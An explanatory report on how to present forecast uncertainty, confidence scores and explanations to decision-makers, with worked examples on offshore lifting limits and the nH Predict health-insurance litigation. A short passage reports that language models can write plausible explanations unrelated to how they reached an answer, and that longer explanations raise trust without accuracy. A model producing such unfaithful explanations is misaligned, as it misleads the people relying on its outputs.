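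Readers who saw the diagram checked the answer less. They opened links from it on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. These readers' accuracy was no better and hardly worse, so the checks they skipped may not have helped much on questions this hard. The three displays also used different methods to calculate uncertainty, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the level of detail.

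### What an explanation contains

An explanation gives reasons for a system's output. Suppose a system gives a pump a 16% chance of failing this month, when the average for the plant is 2%.

*Feature weights* divide the prediction among its inputs. A popular method, SHAP, takes its name from Shapley values, which economists use to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. It estimates how much each input changes the prediction, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs, so that

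prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions.

For the pump, the vibration reading might add 11 percentage points, the bearing temperature might add 5 and a recent service might subtract 2, which raises the forecast from the 2% average to 16%.

A *counterfactual* describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "with vibration of 4.2 mm/s instead of 7.1, the predicted chance of failure would be below 5%". An interval-based counterfactual gives a range instead of one value, such as "with vibration between 3.9 and 4.5 mm/s". *Written reasons* are ordinary prose, such as "The bearing is probably wearing out, because vibration has risen steadily since March."

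*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its output), plausibility (whether people find it understandable and coherent) and utility (whether it helps them do something). A language model can write plausible reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. If a loose sensor exaggerates the pump's vibration, the feature weights will still add up to 16%, and the counterfactual will correctly show what would lower the prediction. A planner might trust the 16% more because the breakdown looks tidy, although it would look just as tidy whether or not the sensor was loose.

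Bayes' rule shows when a convincing explanation should make someone surer:

odds of being right after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong).

Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If a reader finds 90% of its explanations convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, a convincing explanation should leave the reader's confidence at 60%. If the reader finds 90% of the explanations for right answers convincing but only 45% of those for wrong answers, a convincing explanation doubles the odds to 3 to 1, and the reader can reasonably be 75% sure. Explanations therefore help people judge answers to the extent that the explanations for wrong answers have flaws that readers can see.

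### When explanations expose errors

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal and colleagues, weakened early hopes for explanations. According to Poelitz and colleagues, it found that explanations could encourage people to accept an AI's recommendations without improving their performance more than a confidence score alone did. They also describe a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more right recommendations but not to reject more wrong ones.

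Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) replied that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer easier to check. On this view, ignoring an explanation may be reasonable, because reading it is sometimes as much work as solving the problem. A mechanic has no way to verify the feature weight of 11 points for vibration, but can check "the bearing is 15 degrees hotter than on Monday" by looking at a gauge. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites the same study for the finding that showing where and why an AI might fail improved people's reliance more than general accounts of its reasoning did.

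Recent experiments with language models fit this argument fairly well. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. People were right 37% of the time on their own and about 50% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, in words or as a heat map of the image, their accuracy barely changed, at about 49%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

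The researchers then compared four types of support on logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with 20 participants for each type. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%. Adding probabilities made little difference (47.0%), and adding explanations by human experts raised the score to 55.5%. With explanations written by the AI, people scored 72.5%, which was better than the AI's own 60%. They accepted 89% of its right answers, and when it was wrong they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers.

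The written explanations may have helped only with the LSAT questions because they were easier to check there. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text, which is harder to do with a pattern of shapes. But Cohen and colleagues also used different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the visual puzzles and the newer GPT-5 for the LSAT, so the LSAT explanations may have been better. Even with those explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

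Longer explanations aren't necessarily easier to check. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A supplier could therefore make its forecasts look better founded just by having a language model write longer explanations.

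*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A supplier who asks a language model to smooth out an explanation before showing it may therefore remove one of the few signs that something is wrong.

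Explanations can also lead people to disregard correct advice. Fregosi and her co-authors cite a 2024 study by Cabitza and colleagues in which this happened when the explanations were incoherent or irrelevant.

### A house-price experiment

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of a predicted quantity, which is closer to most forecasting. The AI estimated Dutch house prices from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. The 236 participants saw its predictions with feature weights, a single counterfactual, an interval-based counterfactual or no explanation. Each counterfactual described a house the AI would have valued at about €50,000 less.

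In the first part, people saw the AI's prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw interval-based counterfactuals came closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation. In the last part, people saw only a house's features and chose whether to estimate its price themselves or let the AI do it. Those who had earlier seen interval-based counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation made no significant difference, but the three kinds didn't differ significantly from one another either, so the results don't establish that intervals are better than the alternatives.

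The extra reliance may have been sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they estimated the price themselves than when they left it to the AI. But Röber and colleagues never varied the AI's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the same explanations would have made people rely just as much on a less accurate AI. In the middle part of the experiment, people also had to guess what the AI would predict for new houses. The explanations did not make them significantly better at this, even though the interval-based counterfactuals increased trust.

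For half the houses in the last part of the study, the researchers hid three of the ten features from the participants. For those houses, people in every group chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanations no longer made a significant difference. Handing a decision to an AI is reasonable if it has the information the person lacks. A ward manager who is missing a blood test result needs to know whether the hospital's system is missing it too before relying on its forecast.

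Professionals may react less strongly to explanations than online participants do. The nurse-scheduling prototype that Rollwagen and colleagues tested also suggested changes to the rota, such as giving someone a day off, and added a short reason like "reduction of overstaffing". The reasons were faithful because the system took each one from the part of its scoring rule that the change improved most. The planners generally liked them, but in this small study the reasons had no significant effect on how often planners accepted a suggestion or how confident they felt.

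### What to put on the screen

A confidence score is worth showing if wrong outputs tend to get lower scores than right ones and if someone can act on a low score. Past cases are enough to check the first condition. Suppose a system has diagnosed 100 pump faults and got 80 right. Of the 70 diagnoses it scored high, 63 were right, and of the 30 it scored low, 17 were right. A mechanic who inspected only the 30 low-scoring pumps would find 13 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, while inspecting 30 pumps at random would find about six. If the low-scoring diagnoses had been wrong only about as often as the rest, the score would not have helped the mechanic choose which pumps to inspect.

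The second condition depends on the workplace. A low score helps a mechanic who has time to inspect the pump, but a planner who must order a part tonight and has no other source of advice can do little with it. Attaching an action to the score, such as "below 60%, inspect before ordering", is better than leaving each reader to decide what 55% means.

A confidence score is sometimes more useful for choosing automatically between the AI's answer and the person's than for showing to the person. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a rule that used the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same people's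 answers, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles.

The contractor should reject the "High confidence" label. A supervisor who sees it beside the 28% could think the waves will almost certainly stay low, when the supplier may only have meant that the 28% is reliable. The count of rough mornings after similar forecasts already supports the 28% without that ambiguity.

The supplier's panel of influential inputs is little better. It might show that air pressure over the North Atlantic contributed most to the forecast, which would sound authoritative but give the supervisor nothing to check. A more useful panel would be empty on most days and report only problems with the evidence, such as "The site buoy has sent no data since 02:00." On seeing that warning, the supervisor could ask a nearby vessel about sea conditions or wait for the next forecast.

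The display should mention missing data when they could change the output and the reader may be able to supply them. Rollwagen and colleagues describe work by Nourani and colleagues on an interface for predicting risks in intensive care, which focuses on showing the uncertainty caused by missing data. A forecast of a patient's hospital stay could include the note "Made without today's blood results; usually available by 11:00". A ward manager could then put off a decision about the bed until the results arrive. If the missing results make the forecast less certain, the supplier should also widen the forecast's range, because otherwise readers have to guess how much to allow for them.

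Conflicting evidence is worth showing for a similar reason. A system might put a pump's chance of failure at 16% because its vibration suggests a worn bearing but an oil sample shows no metal particles. The percentage alone hides this disagreement, and a fluent paragraph about the vibration would hide it even more. A mechanic who sees both findings and knows that somebody remounted the vibration sensor last week can make a better judgement than the system.

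Showing neither a score nor an explanation makes sense when the reader has no time or means to check the output, or when the explanation would look equally convincing if the output were wrong. A crew that must stop work as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't need to read the reasons first, but the system should keep them for the engineers who review the alarm the next day.

Before adding anything to the screen, the supplier should test it with real users on past cases, including some the system got wrong. Users' opinions aren't enough, because in several of these experiments people liked an addition or felt surer with it even though it did not make them more accurate. If acceptance rises by the same amount for right and wrong outputs, as it did with the highlighted words, the addition has only made the system more persuasive.

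## Setting the decision rule before the forecast arrives

Even with a 28% chance of waves above 2.0 m, the lift will probably go well. A supervisor who asks only whether high waves are more likely than not will go ahead, but that treats a lost day and a damaged module as equally bad. It makes more sense to ask whether the chance of high waves is large enough to justify the cost of waiting. The contractor can work out the minimum chance that justifies waiting before seeing any forecast.

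Setting the rule early also helps with close cases, which LeClerc's players often got wrong. A manager who chooses a threshold in the office, weeks ahead, isn't swayed by the sight of an idle crane.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protection costs C whether or not the bad event happens, and that it prevents a loss of L if the event does happen. Someone who protects always pays C. Someone who doesn't protect pays L with probability p, or pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when C < pL, which means when

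p > C/L.

This is the cost-loss rule, the source of the one-in-six threshold in LeClerc's road-salting experiment. If C is greater than L, protection is never worth buying, even when the event is certain.

"More likely than not" is the right test only when L is exactly twice C. An unnecessary wait wastes C, while a lift that should have been delayed costs L − C more than waiting would have. The two amounts are equal when L = 2C, but in heavy lifting the second is usually far larger.

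The rule assumes that the probability is calibrated, that it refers to the event that causes the loss, and that protection prevents the whole loss. It also assumes that the decision must be made now and that only the average cost matters. A company that lifts every week can decide by average cost, but one that a single accident would bankrupt should start waiting at a lower probability than C/L. Injuries are harder to include because people disagree about how to price them. A contractor can first set a maximum acceptable probability of serious harm, then use C/L to choose among the remaining options.

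### The threshold for the lift

Suppose that waiting for a clearly calm day costs the contractor €200,000 in vessel hire and wages, and that lifting in waves above 2.0 m costs €5 million on average. That average includes lifts that go well despite the waves. For example, one such lift in ten might wreck a €50 million module while the other nine do no damage. The threshold is

200,000 / 5,000,000 = 4%.

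With an 18% chance of high waves, lifting has an expected loss of €900,000, four and a half times the cost of waiting, so the contractor should wait even though the point estimate of 1.6 m is well below the limit. With the recalibrated probability of 28%, the expected loss is €1.4 million.

The contractor may not know either cost very well, so it helps to see how the threshold changes with them:

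| Cost of waiting | Exceedance costs €2.5 million | Exceedance costs €5 million | Exceedance costs €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| €200,000 | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| €400,000 | 16% | 8% | 4% |

Even if waiting costs twice as much as the contractor thinks and an exceedance costs half as much, the threshold is 16%, so an 18% chance still means waiting. If only one cost is wrong, the decision changes only if waiting costs more than €900,000 or an exceedance costs less than about €1.1 million. An error in the probability would change the decision only if high waves were less than a quarter as likely as the model indicates, and the model's record suggests that they are more likely than it indicates.

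A forecast of 5% would make the decision much closer. Lifting would cost €250,000 on average and waiting €200,000, so the wrong choice would waste only €50,000 on average. There is little point in a long argument about whether the chance on a particular morning is 3% or 5%.

A persistent error at low probabilities is more worrying, because a 4% threshold depends on forecasts that are hard to check. On the 90 past mornings when the supplier's model gave less than a 10% chance of high waves, its forecasts averaged 4%, but the waves exceeded the limit on six of them (6.7%). The difference could easily be luck, but the contractor can't tell from this record on which of the 90 mornings the chance of high waves was really below the threshold.

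Fifty runs are also too few to measure a 4% chance precisely, since 4% of them is only two runs. If the true chance is 4% and the runs are independent, there is a 13% chance that none of them exceeds the limit. The supplier could fit a smooth curve to the runs instead of counting them, and separately check the mornings when even the highest run stayed well below 2.0 m.

### When losses vary or waiting only postpones the risk

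A wave height of 2.1 m is less dangerous than one of 3 m. If the loss depends on wave height, the contractor should replace pL with the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, and wait when that sum is greater than C.

Suppose that lifting in waves of 2.0 to 2.4 m costs €1 million on average and lifting in higher waves costs €15 million. The original forecast gave these ranges probabilities of 13% and 5%, for an expected loss of €880,000. The corrected probabilities are about 13% and 15%, for an expected loss of €2.38 million. The chance of exceeding the limit has risen by about half, but the expected loss has nearly tripled because most of the added probability is for waves above 2.4 m.

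If protection prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(eL). For example, a €200,000 measure that halved the loss from high waves would be worth buying only if the probability of high waves were above 8%.

Waiting is a kind of partial protection too, because the module still has to go up on another day. If the later lift has a probability r of meeting high waves, the contractor should wait when

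p > C/L + r.

For a clearly calm day, r is close to zero and the threshold stays near 4%. The threshold is higher if €200,000 pays for only one day of waiting and the contractor would lift on any morning with a forecast below 10%. Such mornings made up 45% of the supplier's record. If days were independent, the contractor would wait 2.2 days on average, at a cost of about €444,000, and then lift with a 6.7% chance of high waves. The threshold would then be 8.9% + 6.7%, or about 16%.

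The recalibrated 28% is still well above that threshold, but the original 18% is only just above it. Recalibration didn't change the answer in the simple calculation, but it matters in this one. The true threshold could be even higher, because rough days tend to cluster and so the wait could be longer than 2.2 days.

Sometimes the contractor can wait for a newer forecast before deciding. Suppose, taking the 18% at face value, that the next forecast is equally likely to put the chance of high waves at 2% or 34%. (If both forecasts are calibrated, the later figures must average 18%.) At 2%, the contractor would lift, with an expected loss of €100,000. At 34%, it would call off the lift, at a cost of €200,000. Deciding after the new forecast costs €150,000 on average, compared with €200,000 for calling off the lift now, so keeping the vessel and crew ready is worthwhile if it costs less than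 €50,000. If the new forecast could not bring the chance below 5%, it could not change the decision, and the contractor would save money by calling off the lift at once.

The last chance to decide comes earlier than it may seem, because a crew can't always stop an operation halfway. Kaasen and Ludvigsen (2022), in *Interrupt Criteria for DP-operated Devices*, define the relevant period as the time needed either to finish the operation or to make everything safe, including an allowance for delays. Gintautas (2015), in *DECOFF Probabilities of Failed Operations*, simulated lifting a wind turbine rotor from a barge onto a floating tower. Once the rotor leaves the barge, the crew has to work for about an hour without a break, so the forecast needs to be acceptable for that whole hour.

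### The alpha factor

Most marine planners don't calculate C/L. They allow for forecast error by lowering the wave limit. DNV, a Norwegian organisation that sets standards for ships and offshore work, uses the formula

forecast limit = α × operational limit,

where α, the *alpha factor*, is less than 1. An operation with a limit of 5 m and an alpha factor of 0.8 can go ahead only if the forecast is below 4 m.

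According to Nodynamics' *DNV-ST-N001*, a guide to the current standard, alpha is smaller for longer operations and larger with better forecasts and on-site wave monitoring. The forecast has to stay below the limit reduced by alpha throughout the planned operation and any allowance for delays. *Alpha factors explained*, a help page for planning software, describes how alpha can also change during an operation, depending on the age of the latest forecast. A new forecast can therefore raise the limit for a given hour even if the predicted waves are the same.

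For a short lift with a wave limit of 1.5 m, Gintautas took these values from DNV's 2011 standard:

| Forecast quality | Alpha factor | Highest acceptable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Class C | 0.705 | 1.06 m |
| Class B | 0.740 | 1.11 m |
| Class A, with a meteorologist on site | 0.780 | 1.17 m |
| Class A, calibrated with measurements | 0.925 | 1.39 m |

Calibrating the best forecasts against measurements thus recovers more than half of the margin.

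These numbers come from records of forecast error. Gintautas describes the calculation as

α = H / H*,

where H is a height that even the largest single wave has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding during the operation, if the forecast significant wave height is exactly right. H* is the corresponding height after allowing for past forecast errors. The larger those errors, the larger H* and the smaller alpha. Using forecasts and measurements from a site in the North Sea, Gintautas calculated an alpha of 0.81 for the 1.5 m limit, close to the value in the table for a class A forecast with a meteorologist.

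The alpha factor and the cost-loss rule can give different answers. DTN, which sells weather forecasts to such operators, gives a DNV value of 0.84 in *How Can I Decrease My Alpha Factor Margin?* for an operation with a 2 m limit that lasts under 12 hours and has no monitoring. This value would allow the contractor to lift whenever the forecast was below 1.68 m. The forecast is 1.6 m, so the alpha factor permits a lift that the cost-loss rule would postpone.

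This morning is unusually uncertain, which is part of the explanation. Applying Gintautas's formula to a 2.0 m limit over three hours, with waves eight seconds apart, gives an alpha of about 0.86 if forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 m. The contractor's 50 runs have a standard deviation of about 0.4 m, which would give an alpha of about 0.75 and a forecast limit of 1.5 m, which the 1.6 m forecast would exceed. A table based on typical errors can't adjust for the uncertainty on a particular morning.

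The same margin can therefore allow very different risks. If the forecast is 1.68 m and the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a significant wave height above 2.0 m is about 2% when the standard deviation is 0.15 m, 10% when it is 0.25 m and 21% when it is 0.4 m.

Accepting a 10% chance of exceeding the limit isn't necessarily reckless. The alpha factor protects against a single extreme wave, and engineers usually design an operation with some strength to spare. The contractor's 4% threshold is lower because the contractor assumes that exceeding the limit costs €5 million on average. If the module and crane could easily cope with waves of 2.2 m, that figure would be too high.

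An alpha factor is also specific to a region. According to *Alpha factors for the calculation of forecasted operational limits for marine operations*, a study of the Barents Sea, DNV introduced the factors for the North Sea and the Norwegian Sea. A contractor working elsewhere should check that local forecasts are about as accurate as those for these two seas.

### Limits based on the probability of failure

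A wave limit stands in for a limit on something physical, such as the load on a crane or the swing of a rotor. With enough computing power, a planner can directly estimate the chance of exceeding that physical limit.

Gintautas and Sørensen (2017), in *Improved Methodology of Weather Window Prediction for Offshore Operations*, tried this on the rotor lift. They simulated the lift in the weather from each run of an ECMWF ensemble and estimated the chance of breaking each physical limit, such as a crane load of 6,375 kilonewtons or a rotor tilt of five degrees. If breaking any one limit counts as failure and the failures are independent, the total probability is

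P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ),

where P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities of breaking each limit. They allowed the lift if this was below 1 in 10,000, the maximum that DNV recommends, in 95% of the runs.

From May to July 2014, the method gave 57% more workable hours than the alpha factor. With measured weather instead of forecasts, it gave almost three times as many as the alpha factor, which suggests how much a perfect forecast would help.

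The 57% comes from a simulation of one unusually delicate operation over one summer. Nobody carried out the lifts, so the figure measures how many more hours the method would allow, not whether those hours would have been safe. The gain also depends on how accurately the simulation represents the vessel and its limits. When Gintautas and Sørensen added 8–9% uncertainty to both the simulated movements and the physical limits, the advantage over the alpha factor disappeared.

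The alpha-factor method may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. The lift was very sensitive to wave period, the time between waves. DNV's tables give no alpha factor for wave period, so the researchers calculated their own, which cut the limit from 5 to 3.9 seconds. In the 2015 analysis, the wave-period limit ruled out so many hours that changing the alpha factor for wave height made little difference. Some of the 57% therefore probably comes from replacing separate limits on wave height, wave period and wind with a simulation of their combined effect, rather than from a better treatment of forecast uncertainty.

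The 95% rule has a gap too, because it ignores how bad the worst runs are. Suppose two of 51 runs showed certain failure and the others almost no risk. The overall chance of failure would be about 4%, but the rule would still allow the lift. Averaging the probabilities across the runs, as Gintautas did in 2015, avoids this problem.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 is much stricter than the contractor's cost-loss threshold. If one exceedance in ten wrecks the module, a 4% chance of exceedance means a 1 in 250 chance of wrecking it. On cost alone, refusing any risk above 1 in 10,000 would make sense only if failure cost 10,000 times as much as waiting, or €2 billion. The limit is stricter partly because it also has to protect people. The 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't predict the accident rate, since exceeding a tilt limit needn't cause an accident, and Gintautas notes that these calculations leave out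 human error.

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, commissioned a more flexible approach from the research institute SINTEF Ocean. In *Operational Criteria for DP-operated Vessels*, Gutsch, Ludvigsen and Solaas (2026) recommend limits based on the "probability of success", the share of simulated hours in which a vessel stays within all its limits. They studied vessels that hold position with computer-controlled thrusters, and simulated up to 100 separate hours for each combination of wave height and period.

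They also criticise the use of a single number to summarise the largest movement in an hour. A common choice is the most probable maximum. The standard model for such maxima is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that the maximum is no higher than x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − λ)/δ)),

where δ sets the spread and λ is the most probable maximum. Setting x equal to λ gives F = 1/e, or about 37%. The actual maximum is therefore higher than the most probable one in about 63% of hours. It is higher than the average maximum in about 43%. An operator who checks only that the most probable maximum is within the limit could exceed the limit in more than half of all hours.

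One of their examples is a gangway between a floating hotel for workers and a production ship. Gutsch and colleagues found that its sensitivity to forecast error depends on the direction of the waves. For waves with a period of nine seconds, a light current and moderate wind, the simulations gave these results:

| Direction of waves | Wave height | Probability of success | Probability of success with waves 0.5 m higher |
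|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the ship's bow | 4.0 m | 97% | 84% |
| 30 degrees off the bow | 2.5 m | 97% | 58% |

A forecast that is half a metre too low does far more harm when waves come from the side of the bow than when they come from ahead. A single alpha factor for both directions would be either too cautious for waves from ahead or too lax for waves from the side.

Each of these percentages is for a known wave height, so a planner still has to combine them with the forecast. Suppose waves are coming from 30 degrees off the bow, with a 75% chance of being 2.5 m high and a 25% chance of being 3.0 m. The overall probability of success is 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 58%, or about 87%. A planner who looked only at the more likely wave height would put it at 97%.

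Gutsch and colleagues use 90% as the minimum probability of success in their examples, but they want operators to choose a level according to the consequences of exceeding a limit. Under the cost-loss rule, a 90% minimum is right when exceeding the limit costs ten times as much as waiting. That might be reasonable if exceeding it would only leave workers stuck on the wrong side of a gangway for a few hours, but 90% would be far too low for the contractor's lift.

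Simulating 100 hours is enough for a 90% minimum, but it can't show that a failure has a probability below 1 in 10,000. Even if the true probability were 1%, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 hours. Gintautas and Sørensen estimated much smaller probabilities by fitting curves to the simulated extremes, so their estimates depend on the shape of the curve where there are few or no results to check it.

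### Choosing between a margin and a probability

The alpha factor has practical advantages that a more efficient method could lose. A supervisor can multiply 2.0 by 0.84 by hand, and a reviewer can repeat the calculation a year later. It needs only a single-value forecast and a table, so a supplier can't make a lift look safer by narrowing the spread of its ensemble. When an inspector asks why the lift went ahead, the contractor can point to a recognised standard.

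Its weakness is that it is the same for confident and uncertain forecasts. On a morning when all 50 runs lie between 1.7 and 1.8 m, a limit of 1.68 m stops a lift that is probably safe. On the contractor's morning, the same limit allows a lift even though nine runs are above 2.0 m. The margin can still look about right on average, because it is too large on some days and too small on others.

A probability rule can tell these mornings apart only if its probabilities are sound, but wave ensembles often have too little spread. MET Norway (2016), the country's meteorological institute, found that they are also often biased compared with measurements at a site. Its statistical correction improved the continuous ranked probability score by up to 40% for wave height and up to 60% for wave period. A contractor who replaced the alpha factor with an uncorrected ensemble could gain extra hours because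 the ensemble understated the risk.

A prediction can be wrong even when the weather forecast is sound. Gutsch and colleagues write that, in their experience, predictions often go wrong because the real loading, thruster settings or current differ from those in the model. They advise leaving the current out of the model when its direction is unknown, because a steady current in the same direction as the waves helps the thrusters hold the vessel steady and can make operations look safer. An alpha factor doesn't correct such mistakes, and a precise figure such as "97% probability of success" could make people less likely to look for them.

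The existing rules leave room for both approaches. According to Gintautas and Sørensen, DNV's 2011 standard allows planners to use ensemble forecasts instead of alpha factors but doesn't define a procedure. Gutsch and colleagues intend their method to supplement DNV's standards. They see ensembles of detailed wave forecasts as the long-term goal, but the simulations are still too slow for daily use. Machine-learning models could speed them up, and Gutsch and colleagues recommend switching back to the full simulation whenever the faster model's output is uncertain.

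For now, the contractor would do best to lift only when both rules allow it. This gives up the extra hours that a probability rule might allow, but it guards against the alpha factor's failure on uncertain mornings and against an overconfident ensemble. Once the supplier has a long record of reliable low probabilities at the site, the contractor can make a case for relying on the probability alone.

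If €200,000 covers the whole cost of waiting for a calm day, the rule could read: "Do not start the lift if the latest corrected forecast gives more than a 4% chance of waves above 2.0 m at any time before the module is secure, or if the central forecast is above 1.68 m." The written rule should include the two costs behind the 4%, so that a planner can recalculate the threshold when the price of the vessel changes.

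## Writing forecasts into contracts

In June 2019 an algorithm called nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On day 17 her insurer stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported her story in 2023.

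The tool's maker, naviHealth, managed nursing-home care for Walter's insurer. nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients. Experts told STAT that the estimate is based on an average, so patients who are sicker than average could lose their care too early.

A less obvious flaw is that the estimate reflects how long earlier patients stayed, which isn't necessarily how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that people also leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A contract that called the output "days of care needed" would therefore misdescribe it.

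### When the forecast becomes a target

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, case managers in 2022 had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1%. The company calculated it across patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten people, the target was to keep their combined stays under 101 days.

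Chance alone would often cause a case manager to miss such a target. Suppose a case manager has 400 patients a year whose estimated stays average 17 days, and actual stays differ from the estimates with a standard deviation of eight days. Even if the estimates were right on average and every patient left exactly when ready, the total days would exceed the estimated total by more than 1% in about one year in three. The case manager could meet the target reliably only by discharging some patients before they were ready.

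A target like this also makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. If the insurer stops paying on the projected day, most patients leave at about that time, so their actual stays will closely match the projected ones.

Former employees told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline. UnitedHealth replied that the target was one of several measures, used company-wide data and did not apply to individual patients. The company has consistently denied that the tool decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that can help care coordinators arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves. Coordinators also use it to help decide when to review whether a stay is still medically necessary. They can approve more care but can't deny it,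 and the company says that only physicians issue denials and that they don't rely on the tool to do so.

That account is hard to reconcile with Walter's case, in which a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast two days before the denial. But her case predates UnitedHealth's ownership, and one case can't establish how thousands of others were handled. A forecast can also influence a decision without determining it. If a review falls on the projected day and the coordinator has a target to meet, the physician may receive a file already weighted towards discharge.

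US regulators responded with rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance programme for older people. Since January 2024, insurers have had to judge medical necessity by the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before it takes effect, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* (2023). The federal agency in charge told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but can't end care based on the prediction alone.

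### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, in a proposed class action named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict instead.

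The case therefore depends on a promise about who decides, and the plaintiffs could win even if nH Predict's forecasts were excellent. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid because they didn't receive the promised review by clinicians.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the people who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board found. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The court left open whether nH Predict decided coverage.

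The lawsuit against UnitedHealth was still open in late 2026. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September allowed the company to amend its answer. It wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set deadlines of 31 December for requesting class certification and December 2027 for being ready for trial, but in September the court told both sides to propose new dates.

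### What the "90% error rate" measures

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. BenefitsPRO (2023) explains that the figure comes from appeals to federal administrative law judges, who allegedly reversed about 90% of the denials they heard. The allegation is serious, but a reversal rate among appealed denials is not the error rate of a forecasting model.

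Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to authorise care in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If patients appealed exactly 12% of 1,000 denials and won exactly 80% of those appeals, reviewers would reverse 96 denials, uphold 24 and never see the other 880. Even if every review was correct, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.6%.

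The complaint gives a much lower appeal rate of 0.2%, which would leave the answer almost completely uncertain. Healthcare Dive attributes that figure to an analysis of 2021 data by KFF, a health policy organisation. The figure probably describes Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people under 65, and that would explain why it is so far below 12%.

The reversals also concern a different question, because a judge decides whether a patient met Medicare's criteria for further care, while nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will stay. A denial could be wrong even if the estimate was right about how long similar patients stayed. If the model overestimates a stay, there may be no denial to appeal, so the reversals wouldn't include that error. To measure the model's error, clinicians who hadn't seen its estimates would have to judge how long every patient it assessed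 needed care, and those judgments would then be compared with the estimates. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's real-world performance.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after 2019. This is better evidence that the decisions changed. But naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as its algorithm, so the increase can't be attributed to the forecasts alone.

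### What the forecast is and who may use it

A supplier and a customer could avoid some of these disputes by defining the output precisely. For a maintenance system, the contract might define it as "the estimated probability that the named machine will stop because of a mechanical fault within seven days, based on data received by 06:00 on Monday". That wording specifies the event, the period and when the forecast expires. For a forecast of a patient's length of stay in hospital, the contract should state whether the number is a mean or a median, require a range beside it, and describe the number as how long similar patients stayed.

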